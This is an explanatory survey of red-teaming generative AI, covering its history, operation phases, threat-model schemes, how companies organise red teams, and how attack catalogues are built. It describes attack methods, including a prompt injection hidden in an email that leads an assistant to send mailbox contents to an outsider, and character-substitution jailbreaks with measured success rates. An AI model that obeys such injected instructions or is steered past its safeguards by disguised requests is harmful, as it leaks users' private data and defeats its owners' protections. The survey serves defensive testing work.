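# Systematic red-teaming of generative AI: attack catalogues, published techniques and the organisation of red teams

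## What a red team tests and how an operation is scoped

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before others exploit them. The group that does this is a red team, and one bounded exercise against one product or model is an operation. Armies and computer-security departments used the method long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. Since about 2023 it has become one of the main ways to check generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or code on request.

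### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Planners who talk only to one another tend to overlook the same things, so somebody had to think from the opponent's side. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units and the Central Intelligence Agency created a "Red Cell".

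Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to imitate attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier computer security writers to distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. Penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a system, while a red team starts with a model of an adversary and maps the vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view.

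Red teaming spread to AI quickly. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague. It doesn't specify which flaws count, who should look for them, with what resources, or what happens to the results. Scoping an operation mostly means settling these points, which a team has to do afresh each time.

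Some assumptions from computer security also don't hold for generative models. An ordinary software vulnerability tends to come from an isolated mistake, such as a web form that passes unchecked input to a database, and a small change to the code repairs it. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that a model's failure often can't be traced to a single mistake. Developers can see the model's inputs and outputs, but they can rarely explain why a particular failure happened. The same input may also produce different outputs, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated.

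Many weaknesses have no known complete fix. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, described a test of twelve published defences for language models. Fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences and adjusted their attacks until something worked. Their attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded, rose above 90% against most of the defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero.

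Generative AI also widens the range of possible harm. A traditional red team is concerned with damage to an organisation, such as stolen data or a service outage. A chatbot can harm its user, or help the user harm someone else, without any security breach.

Specialists in AI and cyber red-teaming have so far learned little from each other. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about the older field of cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and the system's owner agree on aims and rules, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers show practice imperfectly because companies disclose only part of what they do, but the lack of any reported pre-engagement stage fits the complaint that much AI red-teaming starts without a clear idea of which attacker it is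 imitating.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming was originally a way of questioning plans, and that it should begin when someone first proposes an AI product, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Most operations on generative models have a narrower scope and start with a system that already exists.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the layers around a model

Red teams often test two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might find a wording that gets weapon instructions from a model trained to refuse such requests. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker places in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a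 prompt injection, where the attacker may never have opened the product.

Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, wrote in March 2024 that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application combines trusted and untrusted text in its prompt. His definition is slightly wider than the one above, since it also covers a user who types a command into a translation app and makes it talk like a pirate. His serious example is an email assistant that receives a message telling it to look up the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may well let this message through, because its wording is unobjectionable and would be a legitimate instruction if it came from the owner of the mailbox.

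Sources do not use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" uniformly. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two standard references class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection: the 2025 list of leading risks from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This has some basis, because many chat products impose part of their rules through a system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of the user's, and an injection that overrides it also removes those rules. A scoping document is safer if it states who attacks and through what channel, instead of relying on either label.

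The scope for a capable model should include misuse by its own users as well as attacks on them. Willison considered prompt injection much more dangerous than jailbreaking. He wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks mostly led to embarrassing screenshots, and that he had heard of no real crime that depended on one. More recent evidence makes that comparison outdated. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to attack roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

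A comparison with SQL injection helps explain why prompt injection is so hard to stop. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and a poorly written website executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data strictly separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models. A model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve the candidate, nothing built into the model marks that line as data. Training can make the model less likely to follow such instructions, but David C doubts that it will ever rule this out.

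Developers put several safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful use, between a request and a harmful result. A company can limit who has an account and what that account may do. A classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed, can screen the request before it reaches the main model. The next safeguards are the system prompt and the main model's own training to refuse. Another classifier can check the answer. If the model can act as well as write, the application can restrict its tools or ask the user to approve an action. Monitoring may later pick up a pattern of abuse and lead to a blocked account. Few products have all of these safeguards, so a red team needs to know which ones are present in the product it is testing.

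A documented safeguard may also fail to work. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the protections in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. One was a "watch mode" meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looks away. Willison tested it on GitHub and on a bank's website by switching to another application, and the agent carried on both times.

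Writers disagree about how much protection layered defences give. Willison holds that in security 99% is a failing grade, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. Sinha and colleagues still recommend layers because they make attacks harder, and note that the industry has managed unpatchable flaws in processors and internet routing this way. Much depends on whether the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine an injection over several attempts, and that failed tool calls may give them away early. It therefore helps to settle in the scope whether monitoring will be on during the operation, and whether the people watching it will know about the test.

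### The stages of an operation

Published guides cut the work into different numbers of pieces. The Japan AI Safety Institute has three processes, covering preparation, attack, and reporting with plans for improvement. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes four steps and adds that there is no single formula. The most detailed division is the eight-phase one in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which went out for public comment in mid-2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarises the phases in this order:

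1. Planning and scoping. The team defines objectives, brings together the right skills and agrees rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting. Testers gather what they can about the target, for example by inferring from the style of its refusals which family of models it uses.
3. Surface mapping. They chart every point at which someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows and safeguards, and turn the chart into a test plan.
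4. Exploitation. They carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence and escalation. They check whether a successful attack outlasts one chat session, perhaps by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it opens the way to actions the system should not take.
6. Post-exploitation and impact. They establish which data leaked, how far the damage reaches and how severe it is.
7. Evaluation and reporting. They score the results in a form that others can reproduce, and write them up for the people who must act.
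8. Post-engagement and remediation. The defenders receive a way of detecting each confirmed attack, and the attack itself becomes a test for future versions.

In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, some organisations ran a single round, while others used the first results to decide where to look next. If a surprising result can redirect the work, the plan should name the person who may widen the scope during the operation.

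The rules of engagement from the planning phase are a written agreement between the red team and the host, the organisation that owns the system. Sinha and colleagues want it to cover the scope, the threat model, the limits testers must not cross, legal protection for work done in good faith, and the timetable for disclosing findings. The host states which outcomes it cares about. The red team contributes experience from earlier operations and keeps to the agreed bounds. Feffer and colleagues add some easily forgotten questions about the model being tested: exactly which version it is, how it has been fine-tuned, which safeguards are in place, and what stage of its lifecycle it has reached.

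### Microsoft's threat-model scheme

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, through what access, by what means and with what result. In January 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had by then tested more than 100 generative AI products, published the scheme it uses for threat models. The scheme has five fields: system; actor; tactics, techniques and procedures; weakness; and impact. The terms "tactics, techniques and procedures" come from computer security. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as gaining access or extracting data. A technique is a general method for completing a stage, and a procedure is the specific sequence of steps that lets someone else repeat the attack.

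An email assistant attacked through a hidden instruction shows how the fields work together.

| Field | What the team records | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that uses a language model to read and search a mailbox and to send messages |
| Actor | The person whom the team imitates | An outsider who can send the user an email and has no other access |
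| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method at each stage, and the steps for repeating it | Tactics: reach the model, then extract data. Technique: prompt injection by email. Procedure: the outsider sends a message with a concealed instruction; the user asks for a summary of new mail; the assistant reads the instruction, searches the mailbox and sends what it finds to the outsider |
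| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model does not reliably tell its user's instructions from text inside an email, and the application lets it write to any address without asking |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Private data leaves the mailbox |

The weakness here lies partly in the model and partly in the application. No one can fully stop the model from following instructions in the text it reads, but the application is easier to change. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks which information came from untrusted mail, so that the software can ask the user before it sends mail to an unknown address. The product's engineers would not learn that the application could be changed from a report that recorded only "prompt injection succeeded".

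It also helps to assess impact separately from weakness, because the same weakness can be trivial or grave depending on the system. In a translation app with no tools, a successful injection produces a silly translation. To estimate the worst case, David C suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. With the email assistant, the attacker could then search and send someone else's mail.

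Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a quick way to spot features that deserve this attention. It lists three properties an agent may have: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Meta says that until reliable defences exist, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these in one session. Our email assistant has all three. Meta wrote the rule for designers, but a red team can also use it to rank the parts of a large product. The team should not drop a feature just because it has only two of the properties. Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Meta's security researcher Mick Ayzenberg replied that the second property was meant to cover any system that matters, private or not, and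 Meta changed the label on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

### Choosing where to start and what to attack

A team can begin with harms it wants to prevent or with attacks it already knows. Microsoft's team recommends starting with harms, by deciding which impacts would matter in the product and then working backwards to how they could happen. For the email assistant, this would make leaked correspondence a high priority and rude poems a low one. Sinha and colleagues give a reason for this order when they criticise jailbreak researchers for pursuing small improvements in attack success rate without considering what an attacker gains, which is sometimes only material that a web search would have turned up.

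Known attacks take little effort to run, let testers compare one version of a product with the next, and can expose failures that nobody anticipated during planning. Testers told to find anything harmful may still search narrowly. Feffer and colleagues report that testers under time pressure kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. It is sensible to base the operation's questions on the impacts, use known attacks for the first attempts, and set aside some time for testing without a target.

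The team next decides whether to attack the model alone or the whole product. Most of the literature cited here favours testing the product, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is the model or a badly configured server. Sinha and colleagues note that testing components separately can also mislead, because safe components may be unsafe in combination and sound controls can make a secure system out of insecure ones. For example, even if the email assistant's model falls for every injection, it cannot leak anything if the application never lets it send mail and gives it no other way to send data out.

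Still, there are good reasons to test a model by itself. One model may be used in dozens of products, so finding a flaw in the model itself saves a lot of repeated work. Testing without the outer layers also shows what protection would remain if they failed. And when a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for anyone to download, attackers will have the bare model, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) avoids the choice by naming four areas to examine: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure, and behaviour at runtime. A team with a small budget will have to choose, and its report should then state which layers were switched on for each result.

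### Choosing whom to imitate and with what access

The actor in Microsoft's scheme may be a malicious user or an ordinary one who runs into a failure by accident. Willison describes a chatbot that a developer had connected to the documentation for one of Willison's software tools. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search component had found nothing relevant and returned the closest match, release notes containing an example command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. This worked in the same way as a prompt injection, but without an attacker. A red team that imitated only criminals would probably not have asked that question, and so would have missed the failure.

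Imitating ordinary users also reveals the opposite fault, a system that refuses too much. Oathout and colleagues, who count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, say that most people who ask a model for help with cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders. Red teams still need to imitate malicious actors to find rare and severe harms, because ordinary use almost never produces the carefully built inputs that those harms require. The impacts should determine how much effort a team spends on each kind of actor. For example, testing a companion app for lonely people takes many hours of patient, ordinary conversation, while testing a coding agent with access to company servers requires someone to try to break in.

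How much access to give a red team depends partly on how realistic the test should be. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds of testers typically had only the programming interface and worked under a time limit, while hired experts had fewer restrictions and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. Teams that used one language model to attack another usually needed the model's full parameters. The outsider in the email example has none of this access, so a test best indicates whether such a person would succeed when the red team has no more than the outsider's means.

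Testing with limited access is slow, though. A real attacker may have months and a red team two weeks, so access to the system prompt or the logs can help make up for the shorter time. Attacks can still succeed with limited access. In the study of twelve defences, one successful method used an attacking model that could only send inputs to the defended system and observe the outputs, over 32 sessions of five rounds each. The method did need permission to keep going. An operation that blocks testers' accounts after three suspicious prompts therefore measures something different from one that exempts them, though both measurements can be useful. The choice of access level hardly arises for open-weight models, since full access is the realistic condition.

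Microsoft's team also suggests saving effort by leaving out attacks that the model is too weak to understand. Some techniques disguise a forbidden request in a code, or in a picture made of typed characters, so that the safeguards miss it but the model can still read it. If a small model cannot decode the disguise, it returns nonsense, and the team learns nothing about its safeguards. The team can find out whether the technique is worth trying by sending a few harmless messages in the same disguise. It should record which attacks it left out and why, because a stronger model may replace the weak one at the next update, and the attacks could then work. A more capable model can also be easier to talk into producing forbidden content if it follows its user's instructions more faithfully, which is the same quality that makes it more helpful.

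### Writing down what counts as a violation

A red team needs to write down which results count as failures before it starts testing. Oathout and colleagues, who run such tests at the data company Scale AI, prepare a list of what they will test and a set of scoring rules in advance, because two reviewers can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation. Reviewers can't decide by topic alone, since an explanation of how ransomware works and working ransomware share a subject, but only the working ransomware can be used to lock a hospital's files.

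Hindsight is a further difficulty. Graders at Scale AI judge the request before they see the response, because a harmless response makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. A definition that the team writes after seeing the results would suffer from the same bias on a larger scale. It could also be swayed by the testers, who would like to have found something, and by the people who built the product, who would like to ship it. Feffer and colleagues therefore include the criteria for success and the organisation's acceptable level of risk among the questions to answer before the activity begins.

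Even in a simple case like the email assistant, reviewers can disagree about whether the system failed. Suppose it reads the hidden instruction, finds the private messages and drafts the email to the outsider, but waits for the user to press "send". One reviewer will call this a near miss that the approval step handled correctly, while another will call it a violation because people who see many such prompts soon approve them without reading. If the assistant ignores the instruction in nine runs out of ten, the system's owner has to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable, based on how many emails the assistant will read in a day and what is in the mailbox. The owner has to make this decision before the results come in.

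## Dividing the work among staff, outside experts and the public

Red-teaming involves choosing targets, attacking them, deciding whether the product can ship, and fixing the flaws the attacks reveal. In large companies, different people mostly do these jobs. Most of what outsiders know about this division of work comes from the companies themselves, which write more openly about their attacks than about who can delay a release.

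### How five companies organise their red teams

Microsoft has published the most. Its AI Red Team, formed in 2018, at first looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out over 80 operations by October 2024. The team only finds risks and leaves the product teams, which have the resources, to fix them. In one operation, it found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, so an attacker could reach Microsoft's internal systems by uploading a specially made video file. The people running the service then updated the component and cut it off from the network.

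In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (April 2025), the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, says its staff speak 17 languages between them and include specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers. He recalls that when the team first got access to GPT-4 in 2022, its tools and list of known failures no longer worked, and it had to rethink who might attack such a system and what harm could follow.

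The team's workload has since grown. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times the previous year's testing. But the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the twelve months to June 2026. Even if each operation covered several products, the central team probably attacked only a minority of them. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess their own work under company-wide rules.

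For Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, Microsoft's reviewers of sensitive uses worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers then tested for those risks themselves and added safeguards, such as having the agent ask the user before it sends anything that the original instructions did not authorise.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets further rules for the company's most capable models. Under these rules, Microsoft pauses development and deployment if it finds a risk to national security or public safety that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Internal experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Under the framework's first version, from February 2025, executives or their delegates made the final decision to deploy.

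Google's AI Red Team works alongside an older red team that attacks the company by conventional means. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), the AI team begins each exercise with a threat model and takes ideas from Google's threat-intelligence analysts, researchers at Google DeepMind, and a separate group that red-teams for abusive content. Some attacks on AI are possible only from inside the company's network, so the conventional hackers may break in first and give the AI specialists the access they need.

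The team may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and it never touches real customer data, so it sets up artificial accounts as targets. Testers log everything they do, which protects them if someone questions their conduct and lets the defenders tell the exercise from a real intrusion. Afterwards both sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed. The red team writes up each attack as a narrative for the teams concerned, which use it to improve their defences. Fabian and Rosenblatt do not name anyone who can delay a release because of such a narrative.

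Google also has staff who build testing tools but are not a red team. Google Research described one such group, BRAIDS, in 2023. It develops methods that product teams can use to find ethical and safety risks in their own systems.

Less is public about NVIDIA, which had an AI red team by 2023. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, 2023) draws on interviews with the heads of such teams at four companies. NVIDIA described its team that year as a mix of data scientists and security professionals who specialise in attack.

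Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what new models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. In 2025 it belonged to the company's policy organisation, which made it somewhat separate from the engineers whose models it tested. Under the safety policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was fit to release.

OpenAI combines internal testers with many outsiders. In September 2024 the company announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a launch until staff had dealt with safety concerns. So when these companies say who can stop a release, they name an executive or a board committee. A red team has to persuade that executive or committee, and it depends on engineers outside the team to fix the problems it finds.

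### How OpenAI chooses and equips outside testers

Shortly before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, to test its models for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. According to Shrivastava, he was one of about 50 outside experts. The company later invited specialists in any relevant field to apply to its *Red Teaming Network*.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that grew from this. OpenAI's own staff make the first list of areas to test, because they have seen the early results and have expectations about where the new model will be more capable. Each area should have a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. The outside testers can then narrow the list or add to it.

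OpenAI uses the list to decide whom to recruit. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. It also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages. Some testers are individuals, while others come from university groups or firms that sell red-teaming.

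The company next decides which version of the model to hand over, and every choice has a drawback:

- An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do before anyone restrains it. But such a version is awkward to use and may understate the finished model's abilities, and the findings may be out of date by launch.
- A version with some safeguards lets testers try the model's refusals, though it doesn't show how safe the finished product will be.
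- A nearly finished version adds safeguards around the model, but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that will protect the real product.
- The released product has everything in place. By then, however, the public is using it too.

Testers receive written instructions that describe the model and its known limits, any existing safeguards, the priority areas, and how to record results. People looking for unknown risks get a loose brief and can follow their curiosity. In a more structured campaign, OpenAI sets the subjects and threat models in advance.

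The testing interface also affects what people find. API access suits testers who want to send many prompts by script, while the ordinary product shows testers what a user would see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers side by side and ask testers set questions about them. Ahmad and colleagues note that a plain chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling form produces tidier records.

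For each finding, a tester typically submits the prompt and response (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasoning behind it. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers the case. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for example, found that its voice feature sometimes imitated the person speaking to it. This was a defect, since the assistant is supposed to keep to a preset voice, and an impostor could also exploit it. OpenAI added safeguards and an automated check that detects when the voice departs from the preset one.

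Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. This is only partly true of their method, because OpenAI picks the experts, decides what they can see and judges what their findings mean. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this point when they call for outsiders to set the thresholds against which a company measures its risks. They also acknowledge that people who see a model early may gain an unfair lead in their own research or business.

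### What each source of labour finds and costs

Companies rarely publish what they pay testers, so any comparison of costs has to be rough.

| Source of labour | Most useful for | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Secret or unreleased products; repeated tests; attacks that combine AI with ordinary hacking | Salaries; gaps in languages and specialist knowledge; habits formed by knowing the defences |
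| Contractors | Extra capacity; experience from other clients' systems | Fees; a client who sets the scope and can end the test |
| Subject experts | Judging whether an answer in medicine, biology or law is dangerous | Scarce time; often little knowledge of how models work |
| Government institutes | Weapons and cyber risks that call for national-security knowledge | Early access and secure handling; attention mostly to the most advanced models |
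| Paid public competitions | Large numbers of varied attacks on stated goals | Prizes; sorting the entries; attacks that may spread |
| Mass events | A wide range of backgrounds; public understanding | Heavy organisation; very little time per person |

A red team can spend less on subject experts by doing much of the attacking itself and reserving the experts for planning the questions and assessing the replies. Fabian and Rosenblatt point out that many attacks, including prompt injection, need no advanced degree, only the ability to think like an attacker. Judging the answers can be much harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content well enough, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, where they had to ask specialists.

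Sensitive subjects sometimes require many experts. Microsoft had over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries, along with members of the public, help evaluate Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own records. The evaluations covered clarity, tone and helpfulness as well as safety. Clinicians can notice when an answer is correct in general but unsafe for a patient who has left out something important.

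Microsoft also used ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills in the year to mid-2026. Another eight firms and government institutes tested for severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. McCann (2026) reported in *The New Standard* in May that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their most advanced models. A government institute can compare rival companies' models before release, which a company's own team can seldom do, and its staff may have knowledge of weapons that no private employer can ask its employees to have.

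Universities are another source of outside expertise, though a company can't direct them in the same way. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance and gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the gifts carry no conditions, so the laboratories choose their own questions. Their research may produce better methods in a few years, but the gifts don't provide for testing a product due out next month. For that, the alliance also has a network of specialists in particular languages, regions or kinds of attack who can join operations directly.

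Public competitions reach people whom no recruiter would find. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online Arena where anyone can attack models for prizes. In a 2025 contest there, entrants attempted 1.8 million prompt injections against AI agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 of these, or roughly one in thirty, made an agent break its rules. A competition pays only the winners, whereas an employer would also have to pay for the failed attempts. However, the number of successes is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses there were, because entrants who want a prize have good reason to reuse a trick that works. They also have no reason to look for harms outside the contest's stated goals.

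Mass events give each tester less time. At DEF CON in August 2023, roughly 2,200 people attacked models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions, which is long enough for a newcomer to try a few ideas but not to get to know a system. The event brought in many people who had never tested a model and made red-teaming familiar to politicians and journalists. A small group with several weeks is a better use of money for finding deep or unusual flaws in one product.

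### Seventeen interviews in China

Company accounts describe how red-teaming is meant to run. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked people who do red-teaming, or work closely with it, what happens in practice. They interviewed 17 people in China online, including two in trial interviews that helped refine the questions. The other 15 interviews averaged 46 minutes.

Five of the 17 were red-teamers inside technology companies, two worked for outside contractors, and three were engineers who did red-teaming on top of their main job. The others were five university researchers, a product manager, and an expert in risk and crisis management whom a government project had brought in. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Of the 13 who gave the size of their team, ten put it at ten people or fewer, and the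 largest figure was 50.

A sample like this can reveal problems that company accounts leave out and how they arise, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts, so like-minded people may be over-represented. Several of the most striking stories come from one person, with no account from a manager or colleague to compare. Some findings also reflect Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say. Readers can best use the study as a list of things to check for in any organisation.

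Work based on keyword lists, for example, is easy to divide and count, but it misses harmful output that contains no listed word, such as confident but wrong advice. One participant worked on a social media company's system for writing comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each watched for a quarter of a list of forbidden words. When they met to coordinate, they discussed only the words they had been given. The crisis expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to test whether the government's chatbot would repeat any of them.

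In several organisations the same people both attacked and defended, whereas in computer security a blue team defends against the red team. One participant's day included reading about new threats, simulating attacks and recommending fixes. Another tested an app with her colleagues and then identified where to fix it. Microsoft keeps these roles separate, at least officially. Combining them saves money and gets findings to the right person quickly, but testers may stop looking for problems they would have to fix themselves.

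Few participants used any research on the product's users. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were protecting, the answers were vague: teenagers, people who believe things easily, or the customers of one shopping platform. One contractor's company did recruit particularly aggressive users to work among its professional testers. The same contractor described a survey that found older people who receive one false warning from a system are unlikely to trust it again, which testers could not learn by scoring only the wording of answers.

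Eleven of the 15 people in the main interviews had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. Participants complained that the tools gave inaccurate results and did not fit their needs. One used ChatGPT to turn a single piece of false news into many versions for an attack. Microsoft's team, by contrast, uses its own attack software heavily, so the participants' distrust may reflect the tools they had more than automation in general.

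Ren and colleagues group the obstacles into three categories, the first of which is organisational resistance. Eleven participants said that testing began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes came just before launch. A serious finding that late means delay and expensive rework. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the blue team should be allowed to win, to avoid trouble later. Another team, testing weather software, paused the sensors that fed the AI system by exploiting a flaw in the system's basic design, which the defenders could not repair. Managers had enjoyed the team's invented weather disasters and thought of using them in advertising, but after this attack they ordered the team to stop.

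Organisational inertia, the second obstacle, affects even teams that nobody is trying to silence. Testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it where the developers expect. Managers can make this worse by seeking novelty. The crisis expert's manager told him to avoid any method already described online, assuming the engineers would have blocked it. That assumption is risky because many published defences fail against a persistent attacker. Experts can also mislead a team that treats them as substitutes for users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but the standard questionnaires they trusted confused or annoyed people when an AI system sent them, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

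The third name is "organizational mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online shop said regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it would not be the worst in the industry on AI safety: "we'll aim to be the second least." She thought being the safest would spoil the customers' experience.

Earlier testing would help with the first obstacle, since a design is easier to change before it is built. Ren and colleagues recommend this and more research on users, including malicious ones. Neither remedy helps when a manager wants the blue team to win, so the red team also needs to report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date.

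### The strain of reading harmful material

Red-teamers try to produce material that most people would rather not see, then have to read or watch it closely enough to score it. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, especially among testers from marginalised groups, who may be reading abuse of people like themselves. The people Ren and colleagues interviewed found pictures and video hardest. One compared long sessions of labelling such material to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two.

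Most of the testers' employers offered no formal help with distress. Staff looked after one another or kept quiet, and one tester felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress. But the company that made the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to speak to users who became distressed while helping with its tests, which suggests employers can organise such help when they regard it as a duty.

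The work was also divided unevenly. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman at the online shop said that men had at first checked AI-generated pornography there, but some complained that it was affecting their private lives, and some left. She said managers then gave the task to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to resign. This is one person's account of one company, but any employer could end up with the same arrangement by giving the worst material to the people who complain least.

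Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let testers step away from disturbing material. They say Microsoft draws on wellbeing research when it designs its own. OpenAI's method calls for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, which means telling testers what they may see before they agree. Neither company has published figures on how many testers use the help or whether it works. Consent is also less meaningful for an intern who needs the job than for a professor who can decline.

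Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will reduce the amount that people have to read. One of the Chinese participants pointed out that somebody first has to label the harmful examples from which the software learns. A team can still use a classifier for the material it identifies with confidence and show human reviewers only the doubtful cases. But those cases are often the most upsetting to think about, so reviewers would still need shorter shifts and the right to refuse a subject.

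## Building a catalogue of attack techniques

An attack catalogue is an organised, maintained collection of techniques, with examples and results. It lets a tester see which part of a prompt made it work, which model it worked on, and whether several prompts use the same technique. After a few operations, a red team will usually have a folder of prompts that once worked, but a year later it is hard to get this information from the prompts alone. The folder also goes out of date quickly, because a developer can train a model to refuse one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

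### What an entry records

Each entry covers one technique rather than one prompt, because a technique can produce any number of prompts. The most important field is the weakness the technique exploits. Engineers need this to know what to repair, and testers need it to write a new example when the old one stops working. The other fields are the access an attacker must have, an example, the models tested, the test dates, the results, known defences, and the source.

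Failed attacks belong in the catalogue too. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried 13 techniques on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One was character substitution, or "leet speak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. An entry based on their results might look like this:

| Field | Entry for character substitution |
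|---|---|
| Technique | Replace letters in a forbidden request with similar-looking digits or symbols |
| Weakness | Filters that match exact words; refusal training based mostly on normal spelling |
| Access needed | Ordinary use of a chatbot or its programming interface |
| Example | In a restricted store, open to testers on current operations |
| Models and date | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, January 2026 |
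| Results | Success scores of 6.6%, 5.3% and 14.8%, against 7.4%, 7.4% and 21.4% for the same requests in plain English |
| Known defences | Restoring normal spelling before a filter reads the text; models that recognise the disguise |
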